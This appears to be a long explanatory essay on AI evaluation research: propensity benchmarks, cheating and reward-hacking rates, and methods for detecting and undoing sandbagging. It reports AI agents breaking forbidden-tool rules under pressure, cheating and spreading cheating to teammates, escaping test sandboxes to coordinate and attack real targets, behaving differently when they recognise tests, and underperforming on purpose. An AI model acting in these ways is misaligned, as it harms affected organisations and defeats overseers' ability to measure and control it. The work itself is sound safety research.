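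*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released in October 2026 by an overlapping team, extends the method to 28 tendencies, including temporal discounting, need for power, and conformity, with 8,376 items. In an example for cooperativeness, an agent can process a dataset in one hour on a shared computing cluster or in five hours alone. Working alone means missing a deadline and losing $500, so only an agent with a fairly strong aversion to cooperation would choose it.

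The team built the battery but did not estimate any model's tendencies with it. One language model wrote each item to have particular lower and upper limits, and another rated the limits without seeing the intended ones. The two models agreed exactly on 30.5 percent of items and were within one level of each other on both limits for 83.2 percent. One level is a large error on a seven-level scale. In the worked example above, moving the upper limit from 1 to 2 would raise the predicted success of a model with a tendency of 2 from 0.07 to 0.55. Both language models worked from the same written definitions, so their agreement doesn't show that the items measure what their names suggest.

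### Adding pressure by degrees

*PropensityBench* comes closer to a response curve for dangerous behaviour. Each scenario gives an AI agent a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one harmful. The harmful tool is simulated, so the test doesn't depend on whether the model could do the harm unaided. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and describe the consequences. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent is told that the error is not its fault. The agent can keep trying the safe tool, give up, or use the harmful one.

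The agent then receives up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last. The benchmark uses six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, and weakening oversight. The researchers scaled them in advance, as Voudouris and colleagues recommend. For example, the deadline ranges from more than six months away to less than an hour away, and the sender ranges from an automated notification to a board member. Each of the 979 scenarios is combined with each kind of pressure, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

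The table gives the percentage of tasks in which a model used the harmful tool at any point. For the last column, the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
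| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the harmful tool at almost the same rate without pressure, but at very different rates with it. Nobody could have predicted this gap from their behaviour in the mildest condition, so extrapolation, which Voudouris and colleagues recommend when testing in the dangerous conditions is off limits, is risky. The two Gemini models started at very different rates and ended at almost the same one. From the final scores alone, a developer would not know that one of them was already using the harmful tool in more than a third of tasks without pressure.

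Some of the increase may come from repetition. An agent under pressure gets up to 156 turns to break the rule, compared with 12 without pressure, and it sees the safe tool fail many more times. A fair control would send the same number of neutral messages. For some models, more than 90 percent of violations came immediately after a pressure message. This suggests that the messages had an effect, although a neutral reminder might also have prompted another attempt.

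When asked whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain their behaviour. As with the personality questionnaires, a model's answers about a behaviour poorly predict whether the model will do it.

### Cheating, alone and in company

The models in *PropensityBench* date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan has tested newer models by measuring how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file another team was still using. Gray Swan's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In results from late 2026, the score was 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2,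 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Differences this large are informative, even though each score is an average of the kind that Voudouris and colleagues criticise. The smaller scores are harder to interpret. A model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario would score 4 percent, and so would one that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others. The second model's tendency is narrow, so its customers could avoid the situation that triggers it.

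Other agents' behaviour strongly affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the others.

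The effect also carried over to new tasks. Agents then faced a different problem, with no record of anyone else's work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A tester therefore has to control an agent's history, among other features. A cheating rate from agents working alone could badly underestimate the rate in a team.

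### When a capability test exposes a tendency

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, a test of capability, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

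The break-in was evidence of capability, but it also revealed a tendency the evaluation wasn't designed to measure. Many of the agents were inclined to go beyond their assigned task, and to cooperate without permission, when doing so was likely to get them information about their scores. But a developer can't apply the rate of 700 in 1,200 elsewhere. The agents were in contact, and Vaid's results show how strongly one agent's conduct can depend on another's, so the incident is closer to one observation of a group than to 1,200 observations of a model.

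*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure environment and hacked into companies. Smaller violations are common in capability tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests, without prompting any model to cheat. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated and that, when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

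After the accident, AISI measured how often models attempt unsanctioned attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave models a cyber evaluation in which another language model simulated everything outside the agent, so no attack could reach a real target. They also switched off the classifiers that would normally block such activity, to see what the models would attempt. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. OpenAI may have reduced the tendency between the two versions, or the tendency may appear in cyber evaluations but not in ordinary office tasks. Telling these explanations apart would require testing both versions in both settings.

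### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how it behaves. The model might behave better because it predicts that someone will read the transcript, or worse because it infers that nothing in the test is real. *PropensityBench* uses the same term for its messages telling the agent that oversight is weakening, the most extreme of which puts its chance of being caught at 0.01 percent. Those messages test how a model responds to weaker oversight, but don't show whether it has recognised the test.

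If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its measured rate of misbehaviour can be much lower than its rate in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs it takes to be tests and 10 percent of runs it takes to be real. It recognises 80 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real tasks for tests. The measured rate will then be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent, while the rate in real use will be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.1 percent. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

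As AISI notes, the agents in the 2026 incidents attacked real targets even though their prompts asked them to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. This doesn't fit the idea that a model behaves well whenever it knows it is being tested. In OpenAI's case, interest in the scoring seems to have been part of the reason. In AISI's own simulations, GPT-6 Astra may also have recognized that its surroundings were artificial, in which case the rate could overstate what it would do to a real company. None of this evidence isolates the effect of recognizing a test, which would require running the same task with and without signs of a test and separately checking whether the model had noticed them.

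Whether recognising a test counts as a mask depends on how the tester describes the tendency. If the model is said to tend to cheat on a certain task, recognising the test can mask that tendency, as packing masks a cup's fragility. If it is said to tend to cheat when it believes the task is real, a test it recognises doesn't meet that condition, so there is nothing to mask. Voudouris and colleagues include signs of oversight among the incentives that a tester should vary, which treats recognition as part of the situation. Describing the tendency this way is better for an evaluator because it keeps both rates (1 percent and 10 percent in the example) and specifies when each applies.

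Recognition of a test is still harder to deal with than most features. A tester can easily run conversations with and without role-play, but every run the tester sets up is a test, and the model may pick up on signs of this that the tester has overlooked. Adding more scenarios won't average this out if they all share those signs. Building tests from records of real tasks leaves fewer signs to pick up on. Measuring the behaviour in actual use avoids the problem, but a developer can only do that for behaviour mild enough to risk.

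## Searching for a hidden capability

A tester who suspects that a model is scoring below its ability has to search for conditions in which it does better. If the search succeeds, the model has the capability, as long as the method didn't supply it. A failed search rules out only the obstacles that the method could have overcome.

### From better prompts to changes inside the network

The easiest method is to write a better prompt. The tester rewords the question, asks the model to answer as an expert would, or adds a few worked examples. This can clear up a misunderstanding about the task or overcome an unhelpful context. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding by Perez and others that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. But a model inclined to withhold answers may do so however the prompt is worded, so failing to find a capability this way is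 only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Worked examples can also backfire. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) told models to underperform and then added five worked examples to the prompt. Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-24B, each scored about 17 percent on a school science test without the examples. With them, Qwen rose to 87 percent and Mistral fell to 6. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent, so a score of 6 suggests that Mistral recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

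Tools and scaffolds help when a model understands a task but can't carry out every step unaided. A calculator would fix arithmetic errors like those the chemists found in Mythos 5, and a scaffold can let a model run its code, read the error message and try again. But tools don't make an unwilling model try. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a sandbagging model that underperformed on a hacking test even though it had a command line and Python. A model that fails with one set of tools might also succeed with a better set.

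According to Redwood Research, developers commonly apply prompts and scaffolds to a helpful-only model, which lets them test many capabilities on the same model. The other common approach is to fine-tune a model on the particular dangerous task.

The simplest form of such fine-tuning trains the model on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. It can overcome a reluctance that no prompt overcomes, because the training directly raises the probability of good answers. If a model still fails after training on many good demonstrations, that is much stronger evidence of inability than a failed prompt, but it doesn't show what the model could do with tools. If the model succeeds, the training may have added the capability.

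Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own answers, not demonstrations, so it can bring out performance that no available demonstrator could match. But it can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. If a model gives a good answer once in a million attempts and the tester samples ten thousand, the tester will almost certainly find no good answer to reward. A score that stays flat may mean that the model lacks the capability or that it never used the capability during training.

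A tester can also change the model's activations, the internal signals it computes as it processes a prompt. This takes little compute, but it requires full access to the network and a good guess about what to change. If the guess is right, this can remove an obstacle that depends on a few identifiable signals. The weights stay the same, so the model can't have learned the task during the test. If the score doesn't improve, either the capability is absent or the tester changed the wrong thing.

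### Models with a known hidden capability

When a method finds no hidden capability, the tester can't tell whether the method was too weak or there was nothing to find. To judge the method, researchers need a model they already know has a hidden capability. Natural cases are rare, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own by password-locking models.

Researchers trained a capable model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers otherwise. The password carried no information about the task, so the good performance had to come from the weights. Like refusal training, this lock is a possible intrinsic mask, but here the researchers could remove it at will and observe the capability it hid.

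The researchers then tried to recover the good performance without using the password. The natural measure of success is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

(score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password).

If a model scores 20 percent without the password and 70 percent with it, a method that raises its score to 60 percent has recovered 40 of the 50 missing points, or 80 percent of the gap.

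The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The locked models came from the DeepSeek and Mistral families and had about 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The weak models they imitated came from the older Pythia family.

### One demonstration or several hundred

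For tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, while a written solution may run to hundreds of words. A model can also fit one multiple-choice example just by learning to answer "B", which does nothing to undo the lock. It is less likely to learn to reproduce a working program without drawing on what it knows about programming. *Bits That Count*, a study of how much information models absorb in training, reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock much of a capability when the training elicits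 it rather than teaches it.

Demonstrations also helped with problems unlike those in the training set. Training on one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and training on one area of MMLU usually raised scores in the rest, though less evenly. This held even when the researchers had locked different areas with different passwords. But demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked were not very effective. That is discouraging for a tester who has demonstrations only for harmless problems and wants to know whether the model can solve dangerous ones.

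### Poor demonstrations, or none

When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often fell well short of their performance with the password. More demonstrations didn't close the gap. The locked models probably surpassed Llama 7B because they couldn't fully imitate its errors. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their result makes a low score in such a test weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

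Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. Training on correct reference explanations left a large gap on the task of explaining mistakes in code. The strong model had developed its own way of doing the task through reinforcement learning, and using its answers as the demonstrations almost closed the gap. Taylor and colleagues expect a similar problem with reasoning models, because training on another model's solutions could disrupt a reasoning style that works.

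Greenblatt and colleagues also tried several kinds of reinforcement learning. In one, the locked model produced 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. The best methods recovered most of the hidden performance in writing and explaining code. They did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever produced a correct solution. They recovered nothing from a model that had learned to output random text. A few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, since they gave the model better answers to start from.

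Later work found the same weakness in models trained to withhold a capability more deliberately. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning could fail to recover a capability the model had, while training on good demonstrations recovered it quickly.

### Comparing the methods on harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods. It used password-locked models and a harder kind, "circuit-broken" models, which are further trained so that their internal signals are also disrupted when the password is missing. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on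 writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed signal to the activations, failed on both, and the original study recommended fine-tuning.

Niyigaba and colleagues later tested four of the study's models, two built from a base version of Mistral and two from a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
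|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |

Here fine-tuning did much worse than worked examples on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the earlier recommendation. This may be because the fine-tuning demonstrations came from MMLU, while Hofstätter and colleagues had locked the models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that demonstrations from outside the locked subject did little. A tester who used only this kind of fine-tuning would have missed a capability that five examples in the prompt could bring out.

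### A blind test with honest models in it

In these experiments, the researchers knew that every model had a hidden capability. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, withheld that information. One team prepared two password-locked sandbaggers and three honest models. Another team had to identify the sandbaggers and the tests on which each was underperforming. The tests covered reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking and tic-tac-toe.

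The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the figures probably overstate how sure they were.

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
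| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the testers classified only Oak correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, they classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

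Prompting misled the testers more than any other method. They tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and looked for surprising improvements. But honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task. Different models also responded to different prompts, so comparison with a model known to be honest didn't help.

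Reading transcripts was no more reliable. An AI agent the testers used for this found Baobab's score of 49.9 percent suspicious because it was so close to 50. Yew was in effect a copy of the weak model the testers used as their honest reference. They had expected a stronger model, so they mistook Yew's ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

The most useful evidence in the first stage came from probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of dishonesty. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, but they also gave false alarms on honest models, and the testers didn't trust them enough to change their verdict.

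The testers changed their verdict on Cedar after they fine-tuned it on a single transcript of a Claude model solving one problem from a test, and its scores rose sharply. They missed Oak, which was sandbagging only on the hacking test, because they ran out of time before they could train it on that test. A later analysis found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points.

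### Recovering a capability and showing that it was hidden

A single demonstration from the test restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest ones. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the honest reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning problems. The testers kept the training stage with the highest score, which would make small gains look larger for every model.

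In tic-tac-toe, most of the models' scores rose to nearly 100 percent. But the opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves from the demonstration, and its success might not reflect skill at the game. On the hacking test, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, much less than the demonstration did, so the size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much capability was hidden.

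If a model scores higher after training, an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous it is can use the higher score without deciding why the first one was low. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model was withholding its ability has to rule out the ordinary reasons for improvement, or false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose one model in 20 is a sandbagger, and training greatly improves the scores of every sandbagger and a fifth of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 sandbaggers and 190 honest models would improve greatly, so only about one in five of the models that did so would be sandbagging.

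Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers, for now, focus on training models on the test task to remove possible sandbagging. Training on other tasks is less dependable. Training Cedar on a demonstration from the science test raised its score by 17 points in hacking and 41 in tic-tac-toe, because Cedar was underperforming across tasks. No similar training worked on Oak. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests didn't help either, although Hofstätter and colleagues had some success with that method. Taylor and colleagues think Hofstätter and colleagues' training data may have worked better because it was closer to the tests.

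Detection is still useful, because a developer who learns that a model withholds answers has reason to distrust its other results. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests comparing a model's score with its scores on similar tasks, or with the trend across models of different sizes. These comparisons can make an honest model look suspicious, as happened with Yew because of what the testers expected from a model of its size.

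### Changing the activations

Le and colleagues returned in August 2026 to the finding that steering doesn't work. They record a model's activations while it answers honestly and while it withholds, and take the average difference between the two as a direction, *v*, at each layer of the network. During the test, they replace the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t* *v*,

where *v* has length 1 and *t* is the average size of the honest activations along *v*. The subtraction removes whatever the activation had in that direction, and the last term puts in the honest value.

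Ordinary steering instead adds a fixed amount, which may be too small. In one model, accuracy stayed low until the signal had moved about 60 percent of the way to its honest value, then jumped. Le and colleagues change only about five layers and use the same value of *t* for every question, so the intervention can't be supplying the answers.

On multiple-choice questions, the method recovered 94 to 101 percent of the performance gap in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. A direction found with school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology, so the direction seems to track withholding in general rather than a particular subject. But a direction found in models following an instruction to underperform recovered nothing in password-locked models, so a tester would need to know roughly what kind of withholding to look for.

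The main difficulty is getting the honest activations. In the password-locked models, Le and colleagues recorded them with the password in the prompt, but a real tester wouldn't have the password. A version that didn't use it recovered only about 28 percent of the gap on questions about dangerous topics.

The method also failed on circuit-broken models. On one that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method seemed to recover 89 percent of the gap when the researchers looked only at which answer option the model favoured. It recovered 35 percent when they let the model write freely and required coherent text.

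In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text. They compared which heads were active together when a model was honest and when it was underperforming, then switched off the heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most. In all four models they tested, this recovered more performance than switching off randomly chosen heads, and it reduced honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. The gain varied considerably between models.

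A stronger version also trains a small number of new parameters at those heads, using correct demonstrations. The researchers did not use the password to choose the heads. This version reached about 52 percent on both password-locked models in the earlier table, compared with 28 and 18 percent for full fine-tuning, but five worked examples did about as well.

### Would underperformance that arises by itself be as easy to undo?

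In all these experiments, researchers had trained or instructed the models to underperform. A password lock is a simple rule, trained in with examples of both good and bad answers, so the good answers may be unusually easy to recover. A model that came to underperform without being trained or told to might vary its behaviour from case to case, and might adapt to a tester's attempts to elicit more. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with single demonstrations may not carry over to such a model. Redwood Research makes the related point that the locked models were not "coherently misaligned", meaning they had no goal that underperforming would have served.

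Greenblatt and colleagues tested one part of this objection, that a lock added by fine-tuning is easy to remove because fine-tuning makes only superficial changes. They trained very small models to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some had the lock from the start of training, and others acquired it afterwards. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. It is reassuring that a few demonstrations could remove even a lock present from the start, though these models, too, were following a rule that researchers had chosen.

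Some evidence comes from models without any lock. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap in ordinary pretrained models. These models weren't withholding anything, so the result shows how little training is needed to bring out unused knowledge, but not whether a model could resist that training.

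In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained in. One version of Qwen3.6 sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but only in response to prompts that are hard to find. The researchers fine-tuned it on examples of this behaviour, updating only 5 percent of the parameters they would normally train. The model then showed the behaviour at 64 percent of the level that ordinary fine-tuning produced. When they did the same with angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had not found in this model, the level was zero. Limited training can therefore also bring out hidden tendencies that no researcher put there. However, this behaviour involves inventing results rather than withholding a capability, and a model that underperforms on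 purpose might respond differently.

Roger and Greenblatt, two of the researchers behind the password-locked models, answer the objection with an argument about training. If testers have many good demonstrations of the dangerous task, close to the model's best work, the model can either give good answers or give bad ones. If it gives bad ones, training will keep changing its weights until the answers improve, whatever made them bad. They expect that 100 ideal demonstrations would probably close 95 percent of the gap on a problem set as narrow as competition mathematics. They add that more capable models usually learn from fewer examples, which would make a capable sandbagger easier to unlock.

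The argument depends on having such demonstrations, which nobody can write for tasks beyond human ability. Testers would then have to rely on reinforcement learning or hope that training on easier tasks carries over. Roger and Greenblatt concede that a scheming model, unlike a password-locked one, might influence how far the effects of training spread. They also concede that their results with reinforcement learning may be considerably too optimistic.

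## Telling whether training revealed a capability or taught it

When a model solves a chemistry problem after fine-tuning, the tester has to infer whether it had the capability before. The training may have supplied it, much as Martin's electro-fink makes a dead wire live when a conductor touches it. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning has elicited a capability or reintroduced it, unless researchers hid the capability themselves, as with password-locked models.

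Harding and Sharadin accept success after very light fine-tuning as indirect evidence about what the earlier model could do. They suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of computation needed. But they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old weights, so their account doesn't specify how light the fine-tuning must be to count as evidence about the earlier model. A tester can strengthen the inference with a control model, a limit on how much the training could have taught, and tasks that the training didn't cover.

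### Training a control model in the same way

The most direct check is to give the same training to a control model known to lack the capability. The control has the same architecture and size as the suspected model and the same pretraining text, minus the chemistry. The figures below are invented.

| Demonstrations | Suspected model | Control model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 58% | 13% |
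| 16 | 69% | 22% |
| 64 | 71% | 41% |
| 256 | 72% | 63% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 70% |

One demonstration raises the suspected model's score by 46 points and the control's by 2. Both models saw the same demonstration, so the 44-point difference must come from something the suspected model already had. After 1,024 demonstrations the two models score almost the same, so a tester who looked only at the last row would learn nothing about what the suspected model knew at the start.

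The shape of a learning curve also helps show whether training revealed a skill or taught it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) describe a skill made up of separate concepts, all of which a model must encounter before it can do the whole task. If there are ten concepts and each random example covers one, covering them all takes about 29 examples on average. Learning such a skill can start slowly and then speed up, whereas a model that already has the skill tends to improve most at the very beginning. An early jump isn't conclusive, because models also learn the expected answer format from the first few examples, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

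A control model that lacks more than the skill being tested will exaggerate the gap in learning speed. A model trained without any chemistry would learn a synthesis slowly, while one trained on general chemistry but not on that synthesis might learn it quickly. The second model's speed would come from related knowledge rather than an existing ability to do the synthesis. The ideal control would lack only the skill being tested, but making one could require repeating much of the pretraining.

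An untrained network with random weights is a far easier control to get. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried several ways of adapting random and pretrained versions of Olmo3-7B, an open model, to a set of school mathematics problems. The best score was 1.1 percent from random weights and 67.6 percent from pretrained ones. On a test of following instructions, the best scores were 26.6 and 68.5 percent. The control therefore showed that an adapted model could pass about a quarter of the instruction test without pretraining.

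A model can partly know even a single fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned to match medical terms with their identifier codes. It found that the strongest predictor of fast learning was whether the pretrained model already held the pairing but couldn't reliably produce it. The study looks at how fast the model learns each fact, which a simple record of right and wrong answers can hide.

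### How much could the training have taught?

A model can't learn more from a demonstration than the demonstration contains. If a demonstration is 500 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, specifying that demonstration takes at most 500 × log₂ 50,000 bits, or about 7,800, which is just under a kilobyte. If the tester fixes the rest of the procedure in advance, training can produce at most one result for each possible demonstration. Training on the same demonstration a hundred times doesn't raise the limit.

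A kilobyte of text can't hold what a competent programmer knows. If one demonstration of that size takes a model from failing nearly every programming problem to solving most of them, then most of the skill must have been in the weights already.

The useful amount of information is usually much smaller than the limit, because the model could have predicted a good part of the demonstration. Donoway and colleagues measure it with what they call excess description length. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records its loss, which is the number of bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions. After training, the tester measures the average loss on new examples. Then

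EDL = the sum, over all training examples, of (loss before training on the example − final average loss on new examples).

Suppose the losses on four successive examples are 5, 2, 1.2 and 1 bits, and the final average loss is 1 bit. The model has then absorbed 4 + 1 + 0.2 + 0, or 5.2 bits that help with new problems. If the answers in the training set are random, the expected total is zero however long the training lasts, because learning one answer doesn't help predict another. *Bits That Count* applied this measure to several families of models and found that eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

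So few bits can have such a large effect because they select among things the model can already do. Donoway and colleagues describe a model that is asked for 2 + 2. It might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of reply the tester wants.

The bound doesn't show that the capability was already complete. A model might be able to give every step of a synthesis except which catalyst to use. If the catalyst's name is a single token, it carries less than 16 bits, yet training that supplied it would have taught the model something essential. The argument from size works for broad skills, which a kilobyte is obviously too little to teach, but it fails when a skill is missing only one small piece.

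It also limits information, not computation. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet a program that starts with little more than the rules can become superhuman by playing against itself. The rules already determine which moves are good, so the program only has to learn how to find them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the similar point that once a language model has the question, what matters is whether it can compute the answer.

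That paper's own test is reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model attempts problems and receives rewards that don't depend on whether its answers are right, so the rewards can't teach it which answers are correct. If the model improves anyway, that suggests a dormant capability. The model may still have learned to make better use of the information in the questions, so the test rules out only one kind of teaching.

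### Tasks the training left out

If a model trained on one set of facts then starts to recall unrelated facts, it must already have had them, because the training couldn't have supplied them. Researchers use the same reasoning to test whether unlearned facts are gone. The inference is weaker for skills, because practice on one kind of problem can teach a method that works on another. Password-locked models trained on one branch of mathematics also improved on the others, but the researchers already knew these models had the skill.

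Redwood Research explains why a developer might train and test a model on different tasks. If the dangerous task is to misbehave whenever the prompt contains the date 2024, even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn it from direct training, and its success would not show what it could do before training. Training on different tasks avoids this problem but can leave sandbagging in place. Suppose the developer splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model is sandbagging only on collusion, which is in the test set. Training never penalises the sandbagging, so the collusion score stays low. Oak, the model that underperformed only on a hacking test, likewise kept underperforming on it after training on other tasks. Success on a task unlike those used in training is therefore good evidence that the model already had the capability, but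 failure is poor evidence that it lacks it.

### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

These checks are hardest to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model trains on its own attempts and there is no demonstration whose length would limit how much information training could supply. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, but a million grades can carry up to a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Much of language models' progress in mathematics and programming has come from training in which an automatic check grades each answer. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them use old ones more often.

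Their main measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model with a 1 percent chance per attempt will look hopeless in an ordinary test, but over 256 attempts its chance is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 percent. Researchers average this over many problems, and the average can move in opposite directions for small and large *k*. Here is an invented case with two problems:

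| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is much better at a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but their base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Over one full training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

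On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. For two of those problems, the researchers measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled what the base model already tended to write. They concluded that the training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. In contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions raised pass@k well above the base model's at every value of k tested. This is to be expected, since long worked solutions carry far more information than grades do.

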